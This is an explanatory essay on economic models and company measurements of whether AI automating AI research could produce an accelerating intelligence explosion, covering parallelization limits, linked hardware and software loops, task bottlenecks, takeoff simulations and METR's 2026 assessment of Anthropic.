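In the research equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether the workforce grows from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. Trammell finds this implausible for very large workforces. He points out that today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, no matter how many of them joined its staff, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

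He therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can do useful work at once. "Parallelization technology" raises that ceiling. The term covers anything that helps people or AI systems divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time. In AI research, software that coordinates teams of AI agents has the same effect.

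The consequences depend on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard result still holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth keep accelerating.

The 17-month example is quite sensitive to this. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold, so the chips can run ten times as many researchers, but only five times as many can work usefully at once. If this pattern continued, the exponent on A would fall from 1.39 to about 0.97, and growth would slow slightly instead of accelerating. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs in Trammell's model, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to produce one.

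Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together. He also thinks AI could speed up research in other ways, such as by developing better judgement about which ideas to pursue.

But identical researchers also have identical blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with Einstein about it. Extra chips also would not shorten experiments whose steps must be done in sequence.

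Researchers have barely studied what changes the limit on how many AI agents can usefully work together. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show how large a group can get before agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

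### Linking software and hardware

A software loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself may still accelerate when combined with another loop. For example, better AI can help engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of such effects between fields of research.

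The simplest case has only two fields. The table uses made-up numbers to show how much faster discoveries arrive in each field when one of the two technologies improves by 1%.

| | Software improves by 1% | Hardware improves by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software discoveries | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| Pace of hardware discoveries | +0.5% | +0.6% |

If hardware stays the same, software follows the growth law with a p of 0.6. The research equation gives this value when λ is 0.6 and β is 1. That makes r 0.6 too, so growth slows down. Hardware would slow down in the same way if it improved alone. But if both improve by 1%, discoveries in each field speed up by 0.6% + 0.5%, or 1.1%. Together, the two technologies have a p of 1.1, so their growth accelerates.

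The dominant eigenvalue of the two-by-two table is 1.1, the factor by which the table multiplies a pair of improvements whose ratio stays the same. If one technology falls behind, it grows by a higher percentage than the other, so it tends to catch up.

A strong effect of hardware on software cannot start an explosion if software has little effect on hardware. If hardware still speeds up software discoveries by 0.5% but software speeds up hardware discoveries by only 0.2%, the dominant eigenvalue is 0.6 + √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.92. That is below 1, so the acceleration disappears.

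Even the accelerating version is slow at first. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about seven and a half years when p is 1.1, compared with 47 years for either technology alone.

Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other fields leads to a singularity within six years.

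The linked loops therefore make an explosion possible with a lower r, but the underlying technologies no longer improve at their usual pace, because hardware accelerates too. The loops also bring back the delays of building hardware. A company that had used up the software gains available on its existing chips would have to wait for someone to manufacture the better chips its AI systems had designed.

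## Partly automated research and the tasks that hold it back

AI can speed up research long before it automates all of the work. AI systems now do some research tasks and people do the rest, so the pace of research depends on how much the human tasks slow it down.

Imagine a laboratory where every project consists of ten equally large tasks, and extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. AI takes over five of the tasks and does them instantly at no cost. If the people who used to do them move to the other five, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and the laboratory finishes projects twice as fast. If AI takes over nine tasks, everybody works on the tenth, and the laboratory finishes projects ten times as fast. When AI has automated a share α of the work, research can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1−α).

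| Share of the work automated (α) | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 time (no change) |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The formula has the same shape as 1/(1−k) for the nuclear pile, so the last few percentage points matter most here too. Suppose α rises from zero by ten percentage points every year. Research is 1.4 times as fast after three years and twice as fast after five. It is five times as fast after eight years and ten times as fast after nine, so the ninth year adds more speed than the first eight together. If automation stalls at 80%, research stays five times as fast.

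The speed-up also depends on people moving to tasks that AI hasn't automated. If programmers can't do those tasks, automating their work only lowers the laboratory's costs.

Faster research should also make further automation arrive sooner. Suppose AI does 20% of the research and its share is growing by ten percentage points a year, which would bring it to 100% in eight years. If each percentage point takes the same amount of research to automate, and research speeds up in proportion to 1/(1−α), where α is AI's share, the eight years shrink to four. AI's share reaches 43% after two years, 60% after three, and 80% after three years and nine months. The last 20 points take only three months, even with no new staff. However, the last tasks may well be much harder to automate than the earlier ones, in which case they would take longer.

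### When tasks can partly replace one another

Few research tasks are as rigid as those in the imaginary laboratory. For example, a team short of good ideas can test more of its mediocre ones. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a task model that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed to study how AI might affect economic growth. In the model, production consists of many tasks, some of which machines can do, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is between tasks instead of between labour and computing power. Tadepalli applies the model to AI research, with computing power in place of machines.

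If AI labour is unlimited on the automated tasks, the most that research can speed up is

1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)).

When σ is 0, this is the simple formula again. Higher values of σ raise the ceiling very quickly.

| Share automated (α) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times | 8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times | 62 times | 125 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times | 1,000 times |
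| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times | 1 million times |

The difference between 10 times and 1,000 times at 90% automation depends on σ. Published models of AI and growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, taken from studies of how labour and capital replace each other in the whole economy. According to Tadepalli, nobody has estimated σ for the tasks of AI research.

As long as σ is below 1, the remaining human tasks still limit research. Automated work becomes abundant and cheap, so the human tasks make up a growing share of the real cost of research. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and it is why Aghion and his co-authors emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive economic growth.

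AI labour is also limited. In the task model, total research cannot exceed what people and AI systems could do if they were all equally good at every task. A laboratory with equal amounts of AI and human labour can therefore at most double its output, even if AI can do 99% of the tasks. It would need nine times as much AI labour as human labour to get the full tenfold speed-up from 90% automation in the σ = 0 column.

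### From 20% to 100% in three years

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) was an early attempt to simulate the whole process. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority.

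Davidson treats this as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every task than AI that can do a fifth of them. His best guess is 10,000 times, though he thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which gives about 100,000 times. Comparisons between the brain sizes and abilities of people and animals suggest a figure closer to 100 times.

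The speed comes from better software, cheaper computing and more money spent on the largest training run, and these three factors multiply together. Without AI help with research, a simple calculation gives eight years and Davidson's full model gives about twelve. When AI systems take over research tasks along the way, the full model gives about five.

He then ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions, and the median fell to about three years. This was partly because he excluded combinations of assumptions that would have made the AI of the time far more useful than it was, and excluding them tended to shorten the distance. The middle 80% of simulations ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account of the same model, reports a slightly longer median of 3.6 years.

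The table shows how the pace changes as full automation approaches. Each figure is a median across simulations.

| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Time for software efficiency to double | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Software progress becomes six times as fast between the last two rows, even though the model assumes that AI ability improves continuously as research effort and computing power grow. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height but the slope is still very steep. Davidson still put the chance of a discontinuity of more than ten years at around 6%.

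The simulation is an imperfect example of steady inputs because it includes a surge in investment. Davidson assumes that once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and spend much more. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a cap, and spending on hardware research grows at 17% a year instead of about 4%. Automation shortens the takeoff from twelve years to five, but the twelve-year version also includes this surge. The model therefore shows how much automation can speed up a takeoff during an investment boom, but it is less informative about what would happen if funding grew at its old rate.

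The amount of computing power needed to train fully capable AI mattered most for the length of the takeoff, followed by the distance from 20% to 100%. If such AI is easy to train, the distance is probably short, and companies can still make their training runs much larger. The next most important factors were how much researchers get in each other's way, how strongly software responds to research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, and how much the remaining human tasks slow research down.

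Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten tried to prevent the explosion in the model's online version. It disappeared when extra researchers added almost nothing or when the unautomated tasks were an extreme bottleneck. His impression was that neither setting matched what economists observe, although he noted that 100 million AI workers would be an unusual situation. A preset with cautious values throughout also prevented the explosion, even after he restored those two settings. The result is therefore fairly robust to changing one assumption, but less so to changing many together.

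Some of the model's inputs soon became outdated. In 2023, Alexander already thought its date for the wake-up, around 2034, was far too late. Davidson had also made the deliberately cautious assumption that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years. Tadepalli's pooled estimate implies a doubling time of about nine months, and faster software progress would shorten the takeoff. But Kannegieter reviewed the report and gave five arguments that advanced AI would arrive later. Davidson also listed several delays that his model ignores, such as collecting training data, putting new systems to use and moving people to new tasks, and in his personal forecast he gave more weight to takeoffs of ten years or longer.

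### Two conditions for an explosion

Davidson's model combines rising investment, better chips and better software. Tadepalli asks a narrower question: could software alone produce a self-sustaining acceleration?

In his model, software progress helps research by raising AI's capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency, which is how much work it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Unlike in everyday use, an AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient rather than more capable. For example, an AI that already writes code becomes more efficient when it writes cleaner code, and becomes more capable when it can plan an experiment for the first time.

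Improvements in AI efficiency and capability can't replace each other. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory has a practically endless supply of AI programmers but still waits for people to do the tasks that AI can't. Improving only capability lets AI do more of those tasks, but a fixed amount of AI labour is then spread over all of them.

To state the conditions exactly, suppose that a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human share of tasks by μ%. With λ and β from the research equation, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

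efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the r of the previous section. Capability returns are likewise the number of times the ceiling that human tasks impose doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

These conditions can be met even if AI never does every task. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but that share can shrink fast enough that the acceleration never stops. So anyone who argues that the acceleration will stop because a few tasks will always need people must also show that the share of those tasks won't shrink quickly.

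Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, for the reasons given earlier. Capability returns are harder to estimate, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. He therefore works from METR's time horizon. If AI can do all tasks up to a certain length, the share of work left for people is the share made up of longer tasks.

For the distribution of task lengths, he used 96 of METR's test tasks that skilled people had completed under timed conditions. Among the longer ones, the share of work in tasks above a given length falls by about 60% each time that length doubles. Each doubling of the time horizon would therefore automate about 60% of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year in logarithms, and Tadepalli attributes about 46% of this to software. With a σ of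 0.61 and research staff growing at a logarithmic rate of 0.86 a year, this gives

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45.

The 1.31 corresponds to a 60% fall per doubling. Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within the range of published evidence and calculated both returns 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
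| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Only capability improved fast enough in another 37%, and only efficiency did in 7%. Returns were lower for efficiency than for capability in 80% of cases, so Tadepalli considers efficiency the likely bottleneck. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

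However, the capability estimate looks too high. Taken literally, it implies that a horizon doubling every 131 days would cut the human share of research by about 92% a year, so an AI that could do half of research tasks now could do 96% of them a year later. Only 15 of METR's 96 tasks took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can last for months. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

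If Tadepalli fits the distribution to all tasks above one hour, instead of above four hours, the 1.31 falls to 0.52 and capability returns fall to about 1.4. Assuming strict complements (σ = 0) would have a similar effect. Together, the two changes reduce capability returns to about 0.5, well below the threshold, so the human tasks could still be the main obstacle.

### What the 49% leaves out

Tadepalli does not treat the 49% figure as a probability, partly because the data come from a period when AI did little of the research. The figure also concerns self-sustaining acceleration, not years of progress within months.

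An acceleration that barely meets the conditions would be gentle. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the growth rate by about 5%. People could go through several doublings without noticing that the process had become self-sustaining.

Research could still speed up enormously without meeting the conditions. The smaller of the two returns dominates only in the long run. Until then, AI labour may be plentiful while work on the tasks left to humans is scarce, and each task that AI learns to do puts more of that AI labour to use. Suppose a company has 4,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, which is roughly the ratio of the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimated to 5,000 people. With a σ of 0.61, Tadepalli's formula gives about 6 times as much research as people could do alone when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 280 times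 as much when it can do 90%. If efficiency returns were below 1, research would eventually slow down again, but years of progress could happen within months before it did.

The figure of 280 is surely too optimistic for a real laboratory, because the model includes only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Tadepalli regards such computing power as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and describes his work as a theory of AI labour, not a complete account of computing power.

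Some of the other simplifications could make an explosion look less likely than it is. The model treats an AI with far better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue as only more efficient at that one task, although such an AI might change the direction of the whole field. The model also can't describe what happens once AI does everything. The growth rates come from different periods, so their ratios may be too high or too low.

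### Growth spurts

The task model treats progress in software as a single quantity, but AI may be much better at improving some parts of the software than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

They give the example of an AI system that relies on two processes, each with its own computing cost. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency, A, follows from

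1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose both processes start with an efficiency of 2, so that A is 1, and AI systems can improve only the second.

| Efficiency of the second process (A₂) | Overall efficiency (A) | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | – |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 1.88 | 6% |
| unlimited | 2.00 | – |

Even if the second process improved explosively, with each doubling quicker than the last, the system as a whole would become only twice as efficient. If the second process had used 90% of the compute at the start, the limit would be a tenfold gain. The limit is again 1/(1−α), where α is the share of the compute that AI can reduce.

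At Tadepalli's estimated rate of efficiency progress, a tenfold gain would normally take about two and a half years. If AI achieved it in three months, that would count as an intelligence explosion, even though the pace could not continue. Another spurt might follow once AI learned to improve the first process as well, so progress could alternate between fast and slow periods.

A spurt can also end because a process has little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed, even a perfect programmer can only double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when engineers make a finished model run faster. New model designs are much harder to check, because researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether a design works. The early surge could therefore come from the part of the software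 with the least room for improvement, in which case extrapolating from it would overestimate later progress.

### An explosion that the economy barely notices

AI might also become extremely good at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, because better algorithms make AI better at designing algorithms. The loop can accelerate even if the AI can't run a hospital or negotiate a contract.

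Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes AI 40% better at ordinary work, the second 20%, the third 10%, and so on. Even if efficiency doubled a hundred times in a year, AI would end up only about twice as good at that work. Gains could shrink like this if the work required data that no algorithm can supply, such as records of how skilled people deal with unusual cases.

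The line between a narrow and a broad explosion is not sharp. Skills that are easy to check, including mathematics and most programming, would probably improve along with AI research, so a narrow explosion might lead to solutions to famous mathematical problems while messier fields progressed slowly. It might also broaden, because an AI that optimised algorithms could discover a method that learns from very few examples, which would make a lack of data matter much less.

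A narrow explosion would be hard to see in the figures Christiano proposed to watch. World output could grow at its usual rate while AI research made years of progress in a few months. A single new learning method could then spread the gains to the rest of the economy.

### How long will research need people?

People could remain essential to some tasks for a long time. AI may lack good taste in research problems, and people may have to visit a factory, sign a contract or decide whether an experiment is safe. Davidson also assumes that some tasks require physical equipment, which extra thinking by people or AI cannot replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour without any extra equipment would raise world output only about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold.

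These are good reasons to expect a limit on the speed-up, but a few remaining human tasks aren't enough to make that limit low. Packing three years of progress into three months takes a twelvefold speed-up. If tasks are strict complements, AI must do about 92% of the research. If σ is 0.61 and AI labour is plentiful, 62% is enough. Both figures assume that doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery. If doubling the pace takes four times the effort, the requirements rise to about 99% and 86%.

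Someone can therefore agree that AI research will need people for decades and still expect an explosion. The sceptical view is strongest when the human tasks make up a large share of the work and other work can't substitute for them, or when solving one set of tasks creates new ones that only people can do. The models above barely cover new tasks, because they divide up a fixed list. If research kept producing human tasks as fast as AI took over the old ones, neither α nor the speed-up would change.

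The limit can also come from policy, as in Christiano's scenario where people refuse to use AI for AI research and then change their minds. Suppose AI can do 99% of the research, but a company's rules reserve 10% for people. If tasks are strict complements, research then runs at most ten times as fast as before. If a competitor catches up and the company drops the rule, the limit rises to 100 times the original speed within days, with the same chips, algorithms and staff.

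## The feedback loop measured inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to measure things that theorists previously had to assume, such as how much research their AI systems do. They publish few of these measurements, and outsiders can rarely check them. In autumn 2026, however, Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This doesn't show that the acceleration would continue without more chips or researchers, and the best published estimate is that the feedback loop is still too weak for that.

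### The inputs

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast the main inputs to AI progress have grown.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Total computing power of the world's AI chips | about 3.3 times |
| Computing power used to train leading models | 4 to 5 times |
| Staff of leading AI companies | 2 to 3 times |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 1.5 to 10 times |

This growth is extremely fast, but most of it is steady in percentage terms. The computing power used for training has grown at about the same rate since 2010. The efficiency estimates are the least certain in the table. The lowest covers only the main training phase of small models, while the highest covers every kind of software improvement, and there is little data on training runs since 2024.

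OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The company didn't say what the share was, and a 100-fold rise from 0.1% would bring it to only 10%. No company publishes how much it spends on running AI systems for research.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic estimated that Claude, its AI system, led about 1% of the company's AI research and development early in 2026 and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues describe AI-led work as work that AI completes autonomously, with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

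AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose much further, from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If research consisted of complementary tasks, it could go five times as fast with AI doing 80% of them, compared with 1.35 times as fast with AI doing 26%. Neither percentage is right for that calculation, because code is only part of research and the 26% leaves out everything people do with AI assistance.

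Anthropic has also compared its models' judgement on research decisions with that of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. But current models still fail many complex debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

*Research acceleration* (2026) gives OpenAI's view of how AI is driving the company's own research. On the day it was published, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek points out that OpenAI's headline figure measures how much work the company hands to AI agents, not how many researchers they could replace. We therefore can't compare it with Anthropic's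 26%.

### The ECI and the time horizon

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the ECI rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. That rate has changed little since. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. In roughly the two years after April 2024, AI went from writing hardly any of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. If automation had greatly accelerated progress in the best public models, the best score should have started rising faster.

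The writer Ramez Naam similarly argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that the feedback loop was too weak for an explosion. He noted that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat.

METR estimated in January 2026 that the time horizon of AI models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every seven months earlier. Later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was already at least that long. If one model could handle 20-hour tasks and another 100-hour tasks, both might pass nearly every task in the test. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress accelerated again during 2026.

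### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used data that outsiders don't normally see. The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and examined records of staffing, training and test scores, including scores for three unreleased models. They compared how fast Anthropic's version of the ECI rose before and after October 2025.

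It had risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR judged the overall effect to be a doubling, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are handled, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) suggests that the latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. The acceleration at one company is therefore compatible with a much steadier trend across the industry.

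METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by about 80%, and the other factors alone would have raised it by about 20%. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident in this conclusion.

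The assessment also has two serious weaknesses. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the 80% figure.

Anthropic's position changed during the year. In August it said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

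Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a doubling in the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

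On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain.

### How strong is the loop?

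Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast progress is. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. They measure the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

loop strength = return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to software efficiency

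It is if the product is above 1.

The return to research is the r of the earlier estimates, except that research effort here includes experiments and AI labour as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of AI ability to efficiency at 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and ECI scores, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

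Gaining one more point therefore takes software that is about 15% more efficient, since 1/6.5 is 0.15. With a return of 1, research effort also has to grow by 15% to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. A model that scores one point higher provides that extra effort if it makes research 15% more productive. If the productivity gain is larger, progress accelerates, and if it is smaller, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

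To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. When the older model was current, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is roughly 4. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

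### How far to trust the 15% and the 9%

The threshold depends heavily on how fast software efficiency grows, because that rate determines the return to research. The other assumptions are the same throughout the table.

| Growth of software efficiency per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
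| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

All five growth rates come from published estimates. At the highest rate, the threshold falls below 9%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. This fits Tadepalli's simulations, in which efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty.

Research effort may also have grown more than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues had no data on the cost of running AI researchers and assumed it was still a small part of the total. If that cost has become a large part, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

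The figure of 6.5 is based on the assumption that better algorithms improve AI exactly as much as an equal increase in computing power. If some of those algorithms need more chips to work well, the true figure for a fixed stock of chips is lower and the threshold is higher.

The 9% is the least reliable figure, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain behind it is very likely too high. A twofold gain would give about 4%. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Since the best ECI score rose by about 15 points in a year, this suggests roughly 3% per point.

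All of these figures rely on people judging their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report from February and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. A controlled trial would be better, but METR (2026) no longer trusts the results of its own trial. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit.

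It is also unclear how much gains in individual productivity speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. If METR is right that progress has doubled, the fivefold figure looks more plausible.

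An average over 16 points might not show a recent rise in the productivity gain per point. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with their best internal model, double the gain they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scored less than five points higher, that doubling would be a gain of more than 15% per point. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising.

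Spending data would be a check that doesn't depend on self-reports. Older estimates suggest that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI labour. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, AI labour's share of research spending shows how strongly research responds to more AI labour. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would then have to be between half and all of a company's research spending. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but one that high seems unlikely when they still spend so much on salaries and experiments.

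Chan and colleagues write that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their claim is a more forward-looking reading of the same calculation and not separate evidence.

### Doubling the pace with a loop below the threshold

METR's doubling is consistent with the 9% gain per point. If staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, the model implies that growth in AI ability eventually settles at 1/(1−L) times its rate without the loop, where L is the loop's strength. The same formula gives the neutron level in a nuclear pile below the critical point. A 9% gain per point means L is almost 0.6, which would somewhat more than double the growth rate.

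METR's central estimate corresponds to an L of 0.5, and its range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to an L between about 0.2 and 0.7. These values assume that growth has already settled. One measurement can't distinguish an L of 0.5, where the pace would level off at about double, from an L above 1, where it would pass through double and keep rising even if staff and chips stopped growing.

### What sped up progress in 2024?

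AI research by AI can hardly explain the earlier acceleration, since AI systems still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code in January 2025. A new training method may have caused it instead. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. During training, the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The other possibility is that computing power and algorithms kept improving steadily, but the effects of those improvements became larger.

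These explanations predict different patterns. If the cause is a new method, the models that use it should follow a separate trend line, while a general effect of scaling should bend the line for all models. Epoch AI compared the two patterns on four measures of progress and found acceleration on three, including the ECI and the time horizon. Across those three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. Reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

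This favours the new method, but not decisively. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well. Companies may also have put their best staff and most of their computing power into reasoning models, which would make the old method look slower than it really was. The ECI's trend appears to change in April 2024, five months before OpenAI's announcement, although the data are too noisy to date the change precisely.

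The explanations are also compatible. Reinforcement learning achieves little if a model never solves a problem, because the model then has no successes to learn from. Steady scaling may have made models good enough for the method to work, in which case it was a missing component that became effective once the others were ready. Even so, the method roughly doubled the slope of the ECI and did not set off a runaway acceleration. This speedup also involved a change in the underlying technologies, because the method was new.

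### Why the public sees steps

Suppose a company's best internal model gains 1.25 ECI points every month, and the company releases a model every four months. The public sees nothing for four months and then a rise of five points. If the company holds one release back for another four months, the public sees a rise of ten points, even though the pace inside the company hasn't changed. The public would see the same ten-point rise if the company doubled its pace and kept its usual schedule.

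Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard such steps are to interpret. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model is a single data point and may reflect an unusually large training run that Anthropic can't keep repeating. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held Mythos back from wider release from February to June.

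The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. When unreleased internal models are included, the whole trend is steeper. Anthropic earlier estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's estimate is higher because METR had data on newer models.

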